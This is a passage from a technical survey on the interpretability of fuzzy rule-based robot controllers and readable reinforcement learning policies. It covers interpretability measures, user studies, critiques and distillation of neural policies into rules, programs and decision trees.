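Suppose five beams belong to a sector to degrees 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and their readings are low to degrees 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The fraction of the sector with low readings is (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. The curve for "part" then converts this fraction into the degree to which the condition holds. In a sector of 100 beams, one false reading shifts the fraction by about 0.01, so it hardly affects the command. A chair leg that only three beams hit also has little effect, unless the program has learned a rule with a narrow sector there.

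The learning program, called IQFRL, combines genetic programming with iterative rule learning:

1. It turns each training example into a very specific rule by grouping neighbouring beams with similar distances into sectors.
2. It breeds the rules. Crossover mostly makes them more general, by dropping or merging conditions, and mutation makes a rule broader if it is accurate and narrower if it is not.
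3. After 50 to 100 rounds, it adds the best rule to the rule base and starts again with the examples that no rule covers accurately yet.
4. It then searches for the subset of rules that work best together.

The fitness of a rule is 0.99 × confidence + 0.01 × support. Confidence measures how accurate the rule is on the examples it covers, and support is the share of the remaining examples that it covers accurately. A rule with a confidence of 0.90 and a support of 0.1 scores 0.892, while one with a confidence of 0.88 and a support of 0.5 scores 0.876. Because a small gain in accuracy outweighs a large gain in generality, this formula tends to produce more rules.

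Rodríguez-Fdez and colleagues relied on an expert to set up the learning, though they described the method as needing no expert knowledge to process the sensor data. The expert identified three situations (a straight wall, a corner where the wall falls away and a corner with a wall ahead), placed the robot in 1,706 positions to make the examples, and defined the grammar that fixes which conditions a rule may contain. The program learned a separate controller for each situation and another set of rules to choose between them, so a reader has four rule bases to understand.

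They tested the result on 15 simulated circuits, from 20 metres to more than a kilometre long, and on a real Pioneer 3-AT robot in two rooms. They reported that it outperformed several well-known learning algorithms, combined with different ways of condensing the sensor data, by a statistically significant margin. They also used it on a real robot in controllers that followed a path or an object while avoiding obstacles, including moving ones.

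Their case for interpretability was weaker. The program can choose any number of labels for each condition, so one rule may use the fourth of nine distance labels and the next rule the third of seven. They argued that the labels stay readable because every set is evenly spaced. But the peaks of those two labels are only 4 per cent of the range apart, and a program that can use sets of two to ten labels has 54 labels to choose from for each variable. People don't have words for that many distances, so the reader has to use numbers.

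## What was counted as readable, and what people could read

Rodríguez-Fdez and colleagues relied on even spacing, which a program can check without anyone reading a rule. The same is true of most interpretability measures proposed for fuzzy systems. A few researchers did ask people to read rules, and the answers agree only partly with the measures.

### Complexity and meaning

Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, sorted interpretability measures along two axes. One separates complexity, which is how much there is to read, from meaning, which is whether the words fit what the controller computes. The other separates measures of the rule base from measures of the fuzzy sets.

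| | Rule base | Fuzzy sets |
|---|---|---|
| **Complexity** | number of rules, number of conditions | number of labels, number of input variables |
| **Meaning** | consistency, rules fired at the same time, transparency of the rule structure, cointension | coverage, normality, distinguishability, complementarity, closeness to the original labels |

Researchers had already imposed coverage, normality and distinguishability as conditions on tuning. Complementarity requires the membership degrees at every reading to add up to nearly 1, and in a strong partition they add up to exactly 1. A rule base is consistent if rules with similar conditions have similar conclusions. Cointension has its own section below.

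Gacto and colleagues found that most published work used the complexity measures. They considered the total number of conditions a more complete measure than the number of rules, because it also reflects how long the rules are. They found no widely accepted measure of meaning. Only six of the 45 entries in their survey table concern control. The rest deal with classification or with predicting a number, so most of these measures have rarely been used on moving machines.

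The scheme is still in use. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (2026), on water purification, cites it and measures distinguishability by the ratio of shared to combined area, which was 0.72 for the drifted wall-following labels. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) also separates size from meaning, calling them structural and semantic explainability.

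### The wall follower, scored before and after drift

The nine-rule wall follower shows how little the complexity measures capture. The only change in the drifted version is that "near" and "suitable" overlap almost completely. The averages below assume that the robot spends equal time at every distance from 0 to 100 cm and that two heading labels apply.

| Measure | Original | Drifted |
|---|---|---|
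| Rules | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions in all rules | 18 | 18 |
| Input labels | 6 | 6 |
| Input variables | 2 | 2 |
| Most rules fired at once | 4 | 6 |
| Average number of rules fired | 4 | 3.4 |
| Coverage (lowest degree of the best-fitting distance label) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Normality (peak of every label) | 1 | 1 |
| Similarity of "near" and "suitable" | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Sum of the distance degrees | always 1 | 0 to 1.83 |

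The drift leaves all four complexity scores unchanged, but the drifted controller drives into the wall from 5 cm away. A search using only these scores and the training error would select the drifted version.

Three of the fuzzy-set measures show the damage. Consistency also gets worse, because in each of three pairs (rules 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6) the rules now have nearly the same conditions but still give different commands.

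Drift does, however, improve the average number of rules fired, lowering it from 4 to 3.4. Researchers want this number low because a reader then has fewer rules to combine. Part of the drop comes from a dangerous gap in the last 10 cm before the wall, where no rule fires, so a designer who uses this measure also has to check coverage.

### Testing the words by ordinary logic

A label in a fuzzy rule stands for both a curve inside the controller and a concept in the reader's head. Cointension is the degree to which the two cover the same cases. *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, by Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, treats this as the essence of interpretability. Cointension is hard to measure because nobody can inspect the reader's concept directly.

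Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, assessed interpretability with a set of logical laws, which they called the "logical view", instead of human readers. They expected the meaning that readers take from the words in the rules to obey these laws. Their program simplifies the rule base using only logic, then compares its performance with that of the original. If the two perform similarly, readers can rely on the words to understand the model. Otherwise, a reader who reasons correctly from the words will be wrong about what the model does.

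They used classifiers, but the idea also applies to the wall follower. Suppose a designer changes rules 1 and 3 so that all three rules for "near" end in "left". Since the heading must be away, parallel or toward, a reader will shorten the three rules to "if near, then left". If the controller combines membership degrees by taking the minimum, the three rules give a command of 10 degrees per second at 35 cm and +9 degrees, while the shortened rule gives 8.3. If it multiplies them, both versions give 8.8. The reader would shorten the rules the same way in both cases, but the shortened rule is exactly equivalent only with the product.

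Elkan had conceded that his theorem hardly mattered for controllers, because nobody rewrites their rules by logical equivalence. But a person who condenses a rule table to understand it does rewrite the rules this way, so the mismatch between fuzzy and ordinary logic still matters for readers.

Mencar and colleagues ran their check on existing classifiers that different methods had learned from one benchmark dataset. Some failed, even though the structural measures rated them interpretable. In *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension*, Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011) then built classifiers to pass the check, using a program that minimises logical formulas, and reported good accuracy with rule bases simple enough to read. In *Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context*, Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar applied the check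 to classifiers that predict the course of a kidney disease.

*An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* compared two of these measures and found that a search that minimised the average number of rules fired also lowered an index based on the logical view. This is useful to a programmer who wants to compute only one of them, but it is weak evidence about readers, because the logical view assumes how people read rules. People may shorten rules incorrectly, or read "near" as 20 cm when the controller uses 40 cm, and applying the logical laws would detect neither mistake.

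### Seven labels, plus or minus two

Tuning constraints often limit a variable to seven or nine labels, a limit that comes from psychology. In 1956 George Miller reviewed experiments on how much people can take in at once and arrived at about seven items, plus or minus two. In some, people identified single tones from a known set, and they began to confuse tones when the set had more than about six. In others, people repeated lists from memory and managed about seven items. Miller suspected that the similarity of the two numbers was a coincidence.

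Labelling a distance is similar to labelling a tone, so the tone experiments suggest that someone standing beside a robot could not reliably use twelve words for how far away the wall is. But a person reading a rule table does not have to judge distances, because the sensors measure them and the membership functions assign the labels.

Fuzzy researchers usually have the memory experiments in mind. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar argue that a model has to be simple because short-term memory holds little. That is a reasonable general preference, but it doesn't set a limit on the number of labels. Readers can look back at a printed rule base, so its readability depends on how much they must combine to answer a particular question.

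To predict one command, the reader has to combine all the rules that fire. With four inputs, 16 rules can fire at once, however many labels each input has. Limiting each input to seven labels doesn't reduce that number, and it still allows a rule base of 2,401 rules.

Miller's limit is also measured in chunks, and a chunk can be as large as the person's knowledge allows. Alonso and colleagues quote a principle from the machine-learning researcher Ryszard Michalski, who wanted each part of a learned description to be comprehensible as a single chunk. A newcomer to the wall follower may take in only one condition as a chunk, while Mucientes and Casillas, who had designed the task, could summarise 52 rules in eight groups. The same rule base can therefore be within the limit for its designers and far beyond it for an inspector.

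### Studies that asked people

Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009), in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, ran a web poll to evaluate the most commonly used interpretability indexes. The answers varied enormously, although a careful comparison revealed some typical user profiles. Alonso and colleagues concluded that a single number would never be widely accepted and that an index would have to adapt to the problem and the user. They also found that people were much more confident ranking systems than scoring them.

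Their follow-up, *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, arranged the aspects of interpretability in a hierarchy that accounts for each user's preferences. This makes the index's subjectivity more explicit, but it also makes the index less useful for comparing published controllers, because two teams with different preferences would score the same rule base differently.

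Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*, questioned 25 people at a fuzzy-systems conference in Naples in 2017. Each participant saw cards showing the labels and rules of three systems that sorted iris flowers into three species by four measurements. The flat system used all four measurements in one rule base. The parallel and serial systems divided the measurements among several small rule bases, arranged side by side in the parallel system and one after another in the serial system. The participants ranked the three systems by interpretability, first with two labels per variable and then with three.

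| System | Labels per variable | Rules | Ranked most interpretable | Ranked least interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| Parallel | 2 | 12 | 19 | 2 |
| Serial | 2 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Flat | 3 | 81 | 5 | 15 |
| Parallel | 3 | 27 | 18 | 3 |
| Serial | 3 | 27 | 4 | 10 |

Some of the columns add up to more than 25, apparently because some people gave two systems the same rank.

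The parallel and serial systems both have 27 rules, yet about three-quarters of the participants ranked the parallel one first and hardly anyone ranked the serial one first. The arrangement of the rules probably explains the difference, since the reader of a serial system has to follow an intermediate result from one rule base to the next. The flat system, with 81 rules, was ranked first as often as the serial one or slightly more often, although more people also ranked it last.

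Razak and colleagues concluded that a system that is simpler to design is not always more interpretable. Their participants were specialists, who gave their impressions of the cards but did not have to classify any flowers. Someone may find a diagram clear and still wrongly predict the system's output.

Razak and colleagues cited a 2009 study in which Ishibuchi and colleagues used simple test problems to show that minimising complexity does not always maximise interpretability. The most recent study, *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues, 2025), tested the measures directly with users. It introduced FuzzIC, a tool that calculates several criteria from the literature for a given rule base. Some criteria captured features that significantly improved interpretability in practice, and others mattered less than expected. This weakens the case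 for the common practice of treating every measure in the scheme as equally good evidence.

*RuleMatrix* (2018) tested people's reading of ordinary rules, whose conditions are simply true or false, using tasks with right and wrong answers. Nine people aged 22 to 30 used an interactive display of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions, that approximated a neural network trained on diabetes data. They completed 12 tasks in just under 15 minutes on average and were right most of the time. They took longer when a task required them to compare several rules and variables.

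That result suggests that people can manage 20 rules, well above seven, with a good display. It transfers only partly to a fuzzy controller, because predicting almost any command involves comparing several rules. *Fingrams* (2013) addressed this problem with a map of which fuzzy rules fire together, meant to help experts find redundant or inconsistent rules. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) noted that a graphical display for another kind of fuzzy rule, also published in 2013, had never been evaluated with users.

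### Hüllermeier's criticism

Hüllermeier (2015), in *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?*, called the interpretability of fuzzy models a myth. He worked on fuzzy methods himself, and described the article as a short and necessarily subjective position paper. He thought many researchers equated "fuzzy" with "linguistic" and "linguistic" with "interpretable". He argued that proving interpretability would require presenting a model learned from data and inspecting it carefully, which he said almost nobody did. He rejected calculated interpretability measures as a substitute because he thought interpretability could not be measured objectively.

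He had several grounds for his doubts:

- **Rules are not always easier than formulas.** Medicine needs interpretable models, and its standard choice is logistic regression, a formula in which each coefficient gives the direction and strength of one factor's influence. Rule models are almost absent there.
- **Accurate rule bases are large.** A single rule may be clear, but nobody can digest hundreds of them, especially with weights and complicated ways of combining them.
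- **Labels fitted to data may not mean anything.** The data are a random sample, so the sets are partly random too. The ages of a population do not fall into three clusters that match "young", "middle-aged" and "old".
- **A word can tell the reader less than a number.** Only a botanist knows what "petal length is medium" means, whereas anyone can use "between 3.5 and 5.1".

Hüllermeier traced the field's confidence that fuzzy rules are readable to its early years, when experts wrote the rules themselves. An expert who writes a small rule base understands it because it is close to what the expert already had in mind. When a program learns the rules, the person becomes the model's consumer instead of its producer, and the old confidence no longer has a basis. His later paper, *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, gives the example of eight rules with three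 inputs that an expert wrote for dyeing polyester, and accepts that models of this kind are understandable.

The wall-following controllers avoid some of these objections but not others. For the plain rules of Mucientes and Casillas, the designers spaced the labels evenly and a program computed the examples on a regular grid, so the labels did not depend on a random sample. The objection about size applies, since the plain controllers often had more than 50 rules. The objection about random labels applies most directly to controllers like that of Hilali and colleagues, whose fuzzy sets came from clusters of recorded driving. The last objection applies to every wall follower described so far, because an outsider can't tell what "suitable" means without being told that it peaks at 50 cm.

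### The replies

Some fuzzy researchers had already accepted much of the diagnosis. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar wrote that fuzzy logic is necessary for models built on perceptions expressed in language but does not by itself make them interpretable, and that learning driven by accuracy often produces unintelligible models. They drew a different conclusion, that interpretability depends on careful design. In the same journal volume as Hüllermeier's article, Marsala and Bouchon-Meunier's *Fuzzy data mining and management of interpretable and subjective information* (2015) still presented interpretable information as something that fuzzy sets contribute to data mining.

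*A Note to Interpretable Fuzzy Models and Their Learning*, from the University of Ostrava, cites Hüllermeier and directly contradicts him. It refers to an established theory of interpretable linguistic models that programs can learn from data, and demonstrates both properties in four situations. These demonstrations can refute the claim that learned fuzzy models are never readable, but they don't show whether typical learned models are readable, which was Hüllermeier's main concern. A demonstration by a model's designer also doesn't test whether its users can read it.

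*Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025), which bears on his preference for plain intervals, describes a method for converting a fuzzy rule base into ordinary rules with the same decision boundaries. In its example, three fuzzy rules with one condition each become six ordinary rules. The fuzzy version is half as long because overlapping sets can describe regions that are not rectangular. However, a reader of the fuzzy rules has to work out where one outweighs another, whereas the ordinary rules state the boundaries directly. Which version is easier depends on whether the reader wants the general pattern or the answer for a particular case.

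Meanwhile, the assumption that Hüllermeier criticized spread to explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. A broad survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), described rule-based learners as clearly transparent and fuzzy systems as more understandable because they operate in words, although it warned that long rules are difficult to interpret. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) likewise says that fuzzy rules rest on reasoning that is "easily understood by humans", but adds that a system's complexity limits this, and sets strict limits on rules and conditions. These limits are again complexity measures, the half of the scheme that did not detect the drifted labels.

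### Is a readable robot controller easier to repair?

The usual case for readability is practical. Alonso and colleagues listed what a person can do with an interpretable fuzzy model: check it against expert knowledge, add or edit rules, detect inconsistencies caused by misleading data or overfitting, and trust it. Mucientes and Casillas had made a similar case for robots. Experiments could measure each of these benefits.

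The robot experiments from Flakey to the laser-guided controllers of Rodríguez-Fdez and colleagues recorded distances, speeds, smoothness and collisions, but did not measure how well people could read the controllers. A suitable test would give engineers two controllers with the same faulty behaviour, one written in words and one in formulas, and record how often they found the fault, how long they took and whether the repair caused new errors. Without such a test, the claim that readable robot controllers are easier to debug is supported only by argument and a few cases. In the best of these, Golkhatab and colleagues read the five rules their search had produced and deleted three as redundant. However, they were reading their own controller, and five rules is unusually few.

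Readable rules may even be at a disadvantage in certification. An approving authority is likely to want a guarantee about the whole system, and the stability proofs in the fuzzy literature mostly concern rules that end in formulas. Rules in words give an inspector a list to check one by one. Mamdani argued in 1976 that rules drawn from common sense could not produce a runaway, but the drifted wall follower still has nine sensible rules, and an inspector who approved the original table without checking the membership functions would have to approve the drifted one too.

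## Readable policies learned by reinforcement, 2017 to 2026

COR learned from examples for which a program had already calculated the best command. In many tasks nobody can calculate it, because an action pays off only much later. Reinforcement learning handles such tasks by trial. At each step the policy, a function from what a robot observes to what it does, picks an action, and the system returns a number called the reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest return, the sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

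return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Suppose a car receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the top of a hill, and the discount factor γ is 0.9851. Arriving after 50 steps gives a return of about −35, and failing to arrive within 200 steps gives about −64. In most current work, the policy that chooses the car's actions is a neural network with thousands of weights, which nobody can read.

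Distillation fits a simple policy, the student, to imitate a trained network, the teacher. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, fits the student to a record of the teacher's actions. But a student that makes a small mistake soon reaches states the teacher never visited, where it has no examples. DAgger, a method from 2010, therefore lets the student choose the actions, records what the teacher would have done in each state the student reached, adds those examples and fits the student again. A variant called Q-DAgger also weights each state by the difference between the return the teacher expects there and the return after the worst action. A state with expected returns of −10 and −90 gets a weight of 80, and one with −10 and −12 gets a weight of 2, so mistakes in the first, more dangerous state count more when the student is fitted.

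### Fuzzy rules found by a particle swarm

Fuzzy rules and reinforcement learning met long before deep networks. According to *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks*, a 2025 paper on training fuzzy networks, early methods such as GARIC and fuzzy Q-learning assumed that experts would supply the fuzzy sets and the rules. Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2016), in *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies*, removed that assumption. They had industrial plants in mind, where trying out a bad policy is too costly, so their method learns from recorded data:

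1. **Record.** Apply random actions to the system and store each state, action, next state and reward.
2. **Build a model.** Train small neural networks to predict how each state variable will change.
3. **Choose the number of rules.** Start with very few and add more until the policy performs well enough on the model.
4. **Search.** Each particle is a list of all the numbers in one rule base. The program drives the model with that rule base from many starting states, and the average return is the particle's score. Every particle then moves on from its last position, pulled toward the best position it has found and the best its neighbours have found.
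5. **Test.** Run the best policy on the true system, which in these experiments was also a simulation.

Each rule has its own bell-shaped set for every input and a number as its conclusion, so the rules share no words. The command is tanh(α × Σ mᵢoᵢ / Σ mᵢ), where mᵢ is the degree to which rule i fires, oᵢ is its conclusion, α is a tuned number and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A bell curve never reaches 0, so some rule always fires, which prevents the gap that sent the drifted wall follower into the wall. The drawback is that the controller can give a firm command even where no rule fits. Two rules with conclusions 1 and −1 average 0.5 whether they fire at 0.0003 and 0.0001 or at 0.3 and 0.1.

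The team used three standard benchmarks. In mountain car, a weak car has to roll backward to gain enough speed to climb a hill. In cart-pole balancing, a cart keeps a hinged pole upright, and in cart-pole swing-up it must first swing the pole up from hanging. For comparison, the team ran neural fitted Q iteration (NFQ), an established method that trains a neural network on the same records. Where a cell has two returns, the first is for the policy the team selected using the learned model and the second is the average of ten runs, all with 100,000 recorded steps.

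| Task | Inputs | Rules | Numbers to tune | Return that counts as success | Fuzzy rules | NFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 2 | 11 | −43 | −41.99 / −41.93 | −43.12 / −43.28 |
| Balancing | 4 | 2 | 10 | −1.5 | −1.31 / −1.31 | −1.81 / −2.03 |
| Swing-up | 4 | 4 | 19 | −50 | −32.42 / −53.22 | −150.93 / −152.66 |

The fuzzy rules scored better than the network on all three tasks, although the average swing-up run fell just short of the success threshold. On mountain car the difference is about 4 steps, since a car that always needed 65 steps would score −42 and one that needed 69 would score −43.3. The rules had one advantage in the comparison, because the network could choose among only three forces while the rules could also apply any force in between. Hein and colleagues did not claim to beat the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

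With only 10,000 recorded steps, the result for balancing reversed. The selected network scored −0.99, better than any fuzzy policy in the table, and the selected rules scored −3.29. The networks that modeled the system wrongly predicted that a cart could recover after failing, and the swarm found rules that relied on this error. NFQ does not train on the model, so it could not exploit the error.

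### What two rules amount to

The balancing task is symmetrical, so Hein and colleagues let the search find one rule and obtained the other by reversing its signs. The average of such a pair simplifies. If the rules have centres c and −c, the same widths σ, and conclusions o and −o, then

average = o × tanh(c₁s₁/σ₁² + c₂s₂/σ₂² + c₃s₃/σ₃² + c₄s₄/σ₄²),

where s₁ to s₄ are the pole's angle and angular speed and the cart's position and speed. The two rules are a weighted sum of four readings, squashed into a limited range. The nine-rule wall follower likewise turned into a proportional controller when the product replaced the minimum. For predicting a command, the sum is easier to use than the rules.

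Hein and colleagues found a fault in their cart-pole controller from a drawing of its rules. When the pole is upright and at rest and the cart is 2.3 units from the centre, just inside the limit of 2.4, rule 1 pushes the cart further out and the run fails. The fault did not show up in the measured return because every test started within 0.5 units of the centre. This is a rare published case in which reading a learned controller exposed a fault that its score had not revealed. The readers were again the designers. They wrote that they understood every output of the mountain-car rules "with some time for consideration", but they tested no other readers.

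They also read the four swing-up rules as two ideas, each with its mirror image. The first pushes the cart back when it is on one side and moving outward while the pole falls toward the other side. The second pushes the cart further toward one side when the pole hangs down and the cart is between the centre and that side. This second push, which looks wrong at first, sets the hanging pole swinging. The blend of all four rules balances the upright pole, without a separate rule for balancing.

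### Letting the search choose the inputs

Every rule in this method includes every input, which works with four inputs but becomes impractical with many. *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2018) uses an industrial benchmark that imitates the difficulties of controlling a turbine. The benchmark has six observable quantities, and the policy may need their values over the last 30 steps, which makes 180 inputs. A rule that included all of them would contain 361 numbers.

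They compared two remedies. One ranked the inputs by relevance beforehand and gave the swarm only the top few. The other used genetic programming to choose the inputs, the number of rules and the numerical parameters together. It produced a Pareto front of return against complexity, a weighted count of the parts of the rule base. On the cart-pole task, each rule with four inputs adds 31 points of complexity.

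On the industrial benchmark, the swarm needed a complexity of at least 129 to reach an adequate return of −5,700, while genetic programming reached a slightly better −5,635 at a complexity of 94. On swing-up, where all four inputs matter, the swarm found better small policies on the learned model. Its two-rule policies had a median penalty of 47 on that model, within the limit of 50, although the earlier study had put the minimum at four rules. The later search ran ten times as many rounds, so the number of rules a task seems to need depends partly on how long the search runs.

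Some rules are still hard to interpret. For one action, the top-ranked inputs included the plant's consumption 13 steps earlier, and a rule about that input is easy to read but doesn't explain why that moment matters. *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2023) returns to partitions shared by the rules. Each rule votes for exactly one action, and a condition can join several labels with "or" or leave an input out, as in Hoffmann's wall follower.

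### Fuzzy networks and language models

A fuzzy controller with smooth sets is also a kind of neural network and can be trained in the same way. *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) trains one to imitate a deep reinforcement learning model. Each rule has its own bell curve for every input, so four rules with eight inputs would contain 32 curves.

*On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (Shankar, Louw and Cohen, 2025) describes training a neuro-fuzzy policy directly from rewards with PPO, a widely used method. All four runs reached the maximum return of 500 on cart-pole balancing. The abstract reports no variation after 20,000 updates, but returns dipped in two runs at around 50,000, and a tighter limit on the size of each update steadied those runs.

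They presented the result as a step toward explainable agents, but two ordinary network layers with about 17,000 weights first convert the four readings into 127 intermediate features, which the 16 fuzzy units take as input. The rules' conditions therefore refer to quantities that no sensor measures and that have no verbal description. Hein and colleagues had solved a similar task with two rules and ten tuned numbers, so one can infer little about a policy's readability from the label "fuzzy".

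*Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules* (2026) measures both accuracy and readability on the continuous version of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land gently. The distilled rules agree with the original policy 81.5 per cent of the time, 21 percentage points more than decision trees do. One rule, in effect, fires the main engine and corrects to the right when the lander drifts left at high altitude. The paper calculates three proxies for readability: how focused an explanation is on particular rules, whether the fuzzy sets cover the inputs, and how varied the control modes are. Triangular fuzzy sets scored 0.814 on focus, and bell-shaped sets scored 0.723.

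Fidelity, the rate at which a policy agrees with its teacher, is weaker evidence of performance than return. A lander that matches its teacher on four steps out of five may still crash if they disagree in the last metre. The coverage measure resembles the condition earlier researchers imposed on tuning. *KANFIS* (2026), a neuro-fuzzy prediction method, revives two other old remedies by penalising rules that fire in the same places and aiming for two or three conditions per rule.

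*Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) describes another fuzzy policy, which picks actions at random with probabilities that depend on the rules. Each rule has a weight, and the policy adds up the rules' weighted support for each action, then uses a temperature T to convert the totals into probabilities. If the total support is 0.6 for left and 0.2 for right, the robot goes left 88 per cent of the time when T is 0.2 and 60 per cent when T is 1. A reader can tell from the rules which action is more likely, but needs T to work out how much more likely it is.

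Language models have been used alongside fuzzy rules more often than to write them. In *When Semantics Connect the Swarm* (2025), which studies teams of underwater robots, a language model turns descriptions of the scene into values of the fuzzy variables, and two rule tables based on expert knowledge steer the robots. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) extracts fuzzy rules that describe an existing pendulum controller and uses GPT-5.2 to restate them in plain sentences. The rules show that the direction of the push depends mainly on which way the pendulum is moving, and its strength on how far the pendulum leans. These rules only approximate the controller, so they may mislead a reader about what it does.

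### Policies as programs and trees

A second line of work writes the policy without fuzzy sets, as a program, a list of rules or a decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no tests ending in an action (a leaf). Two 2018 papers set its direction. Verma and colleagues introduced programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, and Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, the source of Q-DAgger. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes the first method as searching a language of possible policies, guided by a trained network, and VIPER as extracting decision trees that a program can formally verify.

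Language models now do part of that search. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) uses a language model to propose and revise control programs based on images of their behavior, and reports performance comparable to PPO on two standard benchmarks. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) also evolves programs and describes them as compact and human-readable, a description similar to the claims that early fuzzy designers made for their rules.

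*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) checks a language model's explanations of a policy more strictly, by converting them into rules and running the rules as a policy. If an explanation is right, its rules should perform well, and on certain tasks the rules performed satisfactorily.

### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared kinds of policy on a much larger scale than the robot studies had. They took trained networks from a public collection and distilled them into four classes:

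- **Linear policies**, which compute one weighted sum per action and take the largest.
- **Decision trees** with 4 to 128 nodes, where each test concerns one input.
- **Oblique trees** of the same sizes, where a test can combine inputs.
- **Small neural networks**, from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 units.

The tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated walking, running or swimming robots, and four Atari games. For the games, the policies received the positions of objects instead of raw images. The team repeated the distillation with different methods and amounts of data and produced about 40,000 policies.

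Kohler and colleagues thought tests with people too expensive at this scale, so they measured interpretability with two proxies. Both are based on simulatability, the idea that a policy is interpretable if a person can work through it. The time a processor takes to compute one action represents the effort of predicting a single action, and the size of the program in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it. Array operations and similar shortcuts would distort both measures, so the team first "unfolded" every policy into plain Python, one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same class scored almost alike however many parameters they had.

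Their printed example is a linear policy for mountain car:

- push left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
- no push: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63
- push right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02 the sums are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. At velocity −0.02 they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and it pushes left. The policy mostly accelerates the way the car is already moving, which matches Hein and colleagues' description of a simple good policy for this task. But at position 0 and velocity 0.06 the sums are −1.27, 0.73 and 0.55, and the car coasts. This exception is hard to see from the nine coefficients without doing the arithmetic.

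The two stand-ins for interpretability, computing time and size, gave different results. By computing time, trees were more interpretable than networks, because a tree uses only one path for each action. By size, a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues regarded this as support for their method, since user studies had favoured trees and the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton had argued that a compact network may be easier to grasp than a very deep tree. The support is modest, because measures that can fit either opinion do not show which one is true of human readers. Measuring size in bytes also makes a program count as less interpretable if it uses "position" instead of "s[0]", although the longer name is easier to read.

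On reward, the answer varied with the task:

- On classic control the students almost always matched their teachers. On the simulated robots and the games they did not match them on average.
- Small networks most often did best on classic control, and trees on the games.
- On Lunar Lander, policies could become more interpretable up to a point without losing reward, and a small network gave the best compromise. On Pong a tree did, and only policies that were interpretable enough solved the game.
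- No small policy solved Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs.

In a statistical model that predicted interpretability from features of the task, the number of inputs had 81 per cent of the weight when interpretability was measured by computing time and 36 per cent when it was measured by size. Before reporting these trade-offs, the team picked the best policy of each class and ran it again on 100 new episodes. This avoids the selection bias that had inflated the results of every method in the 2010 wall-following comparison. The standard for counting a task as solved was looser, because the team lowered some thresholds that it found too strict. For the one-legged Hopper, it lowered the threshold from 3,800 to 2,000 because the available teacher reached only 2,200.

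They also timed formal verification, in which a solver searches for a forbidden case, such as a lander that fires toward the ground when it is already low. For small neural networks, the time rose steeply with network size. They did not time trees, which need different software. An inspector could use a proof that no forbidden case exists whether or not the policy is readable, so fast verification is a separate benefit from readability.

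### Pruning a tree leaf by leaf

Distilled trees can be huge. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a manuscript under revision, Ringer and Tokic (2026) let each tree grow to 1,024 leaves and then cut it back, recording the return after every cut. They measure readability by the number of leaves.

The first comparison is between the teachers and the unpruned trees. The table gives their average reward per episode on six of the ten tasks. It also lists the number of inputs for each task, taken from the study by Kohler and colleagues.

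| Task | Inputs | Teacher network | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | −101 | −102 |
| Cart-pole balancing | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 8 | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree performed almost as well as its teacher on the simple tasks. It did 44 and 54 per cent worse on the two running and walking robots, which Ringer and Tokic attributed to the limit of 1,024 leaves. The tree beat its teacher on the ordinary Lunar Lander, and they suggested that the teacher had overfitted. However, that teacher was easy to beat because it scored below 200, the usual threshold for solving the task.

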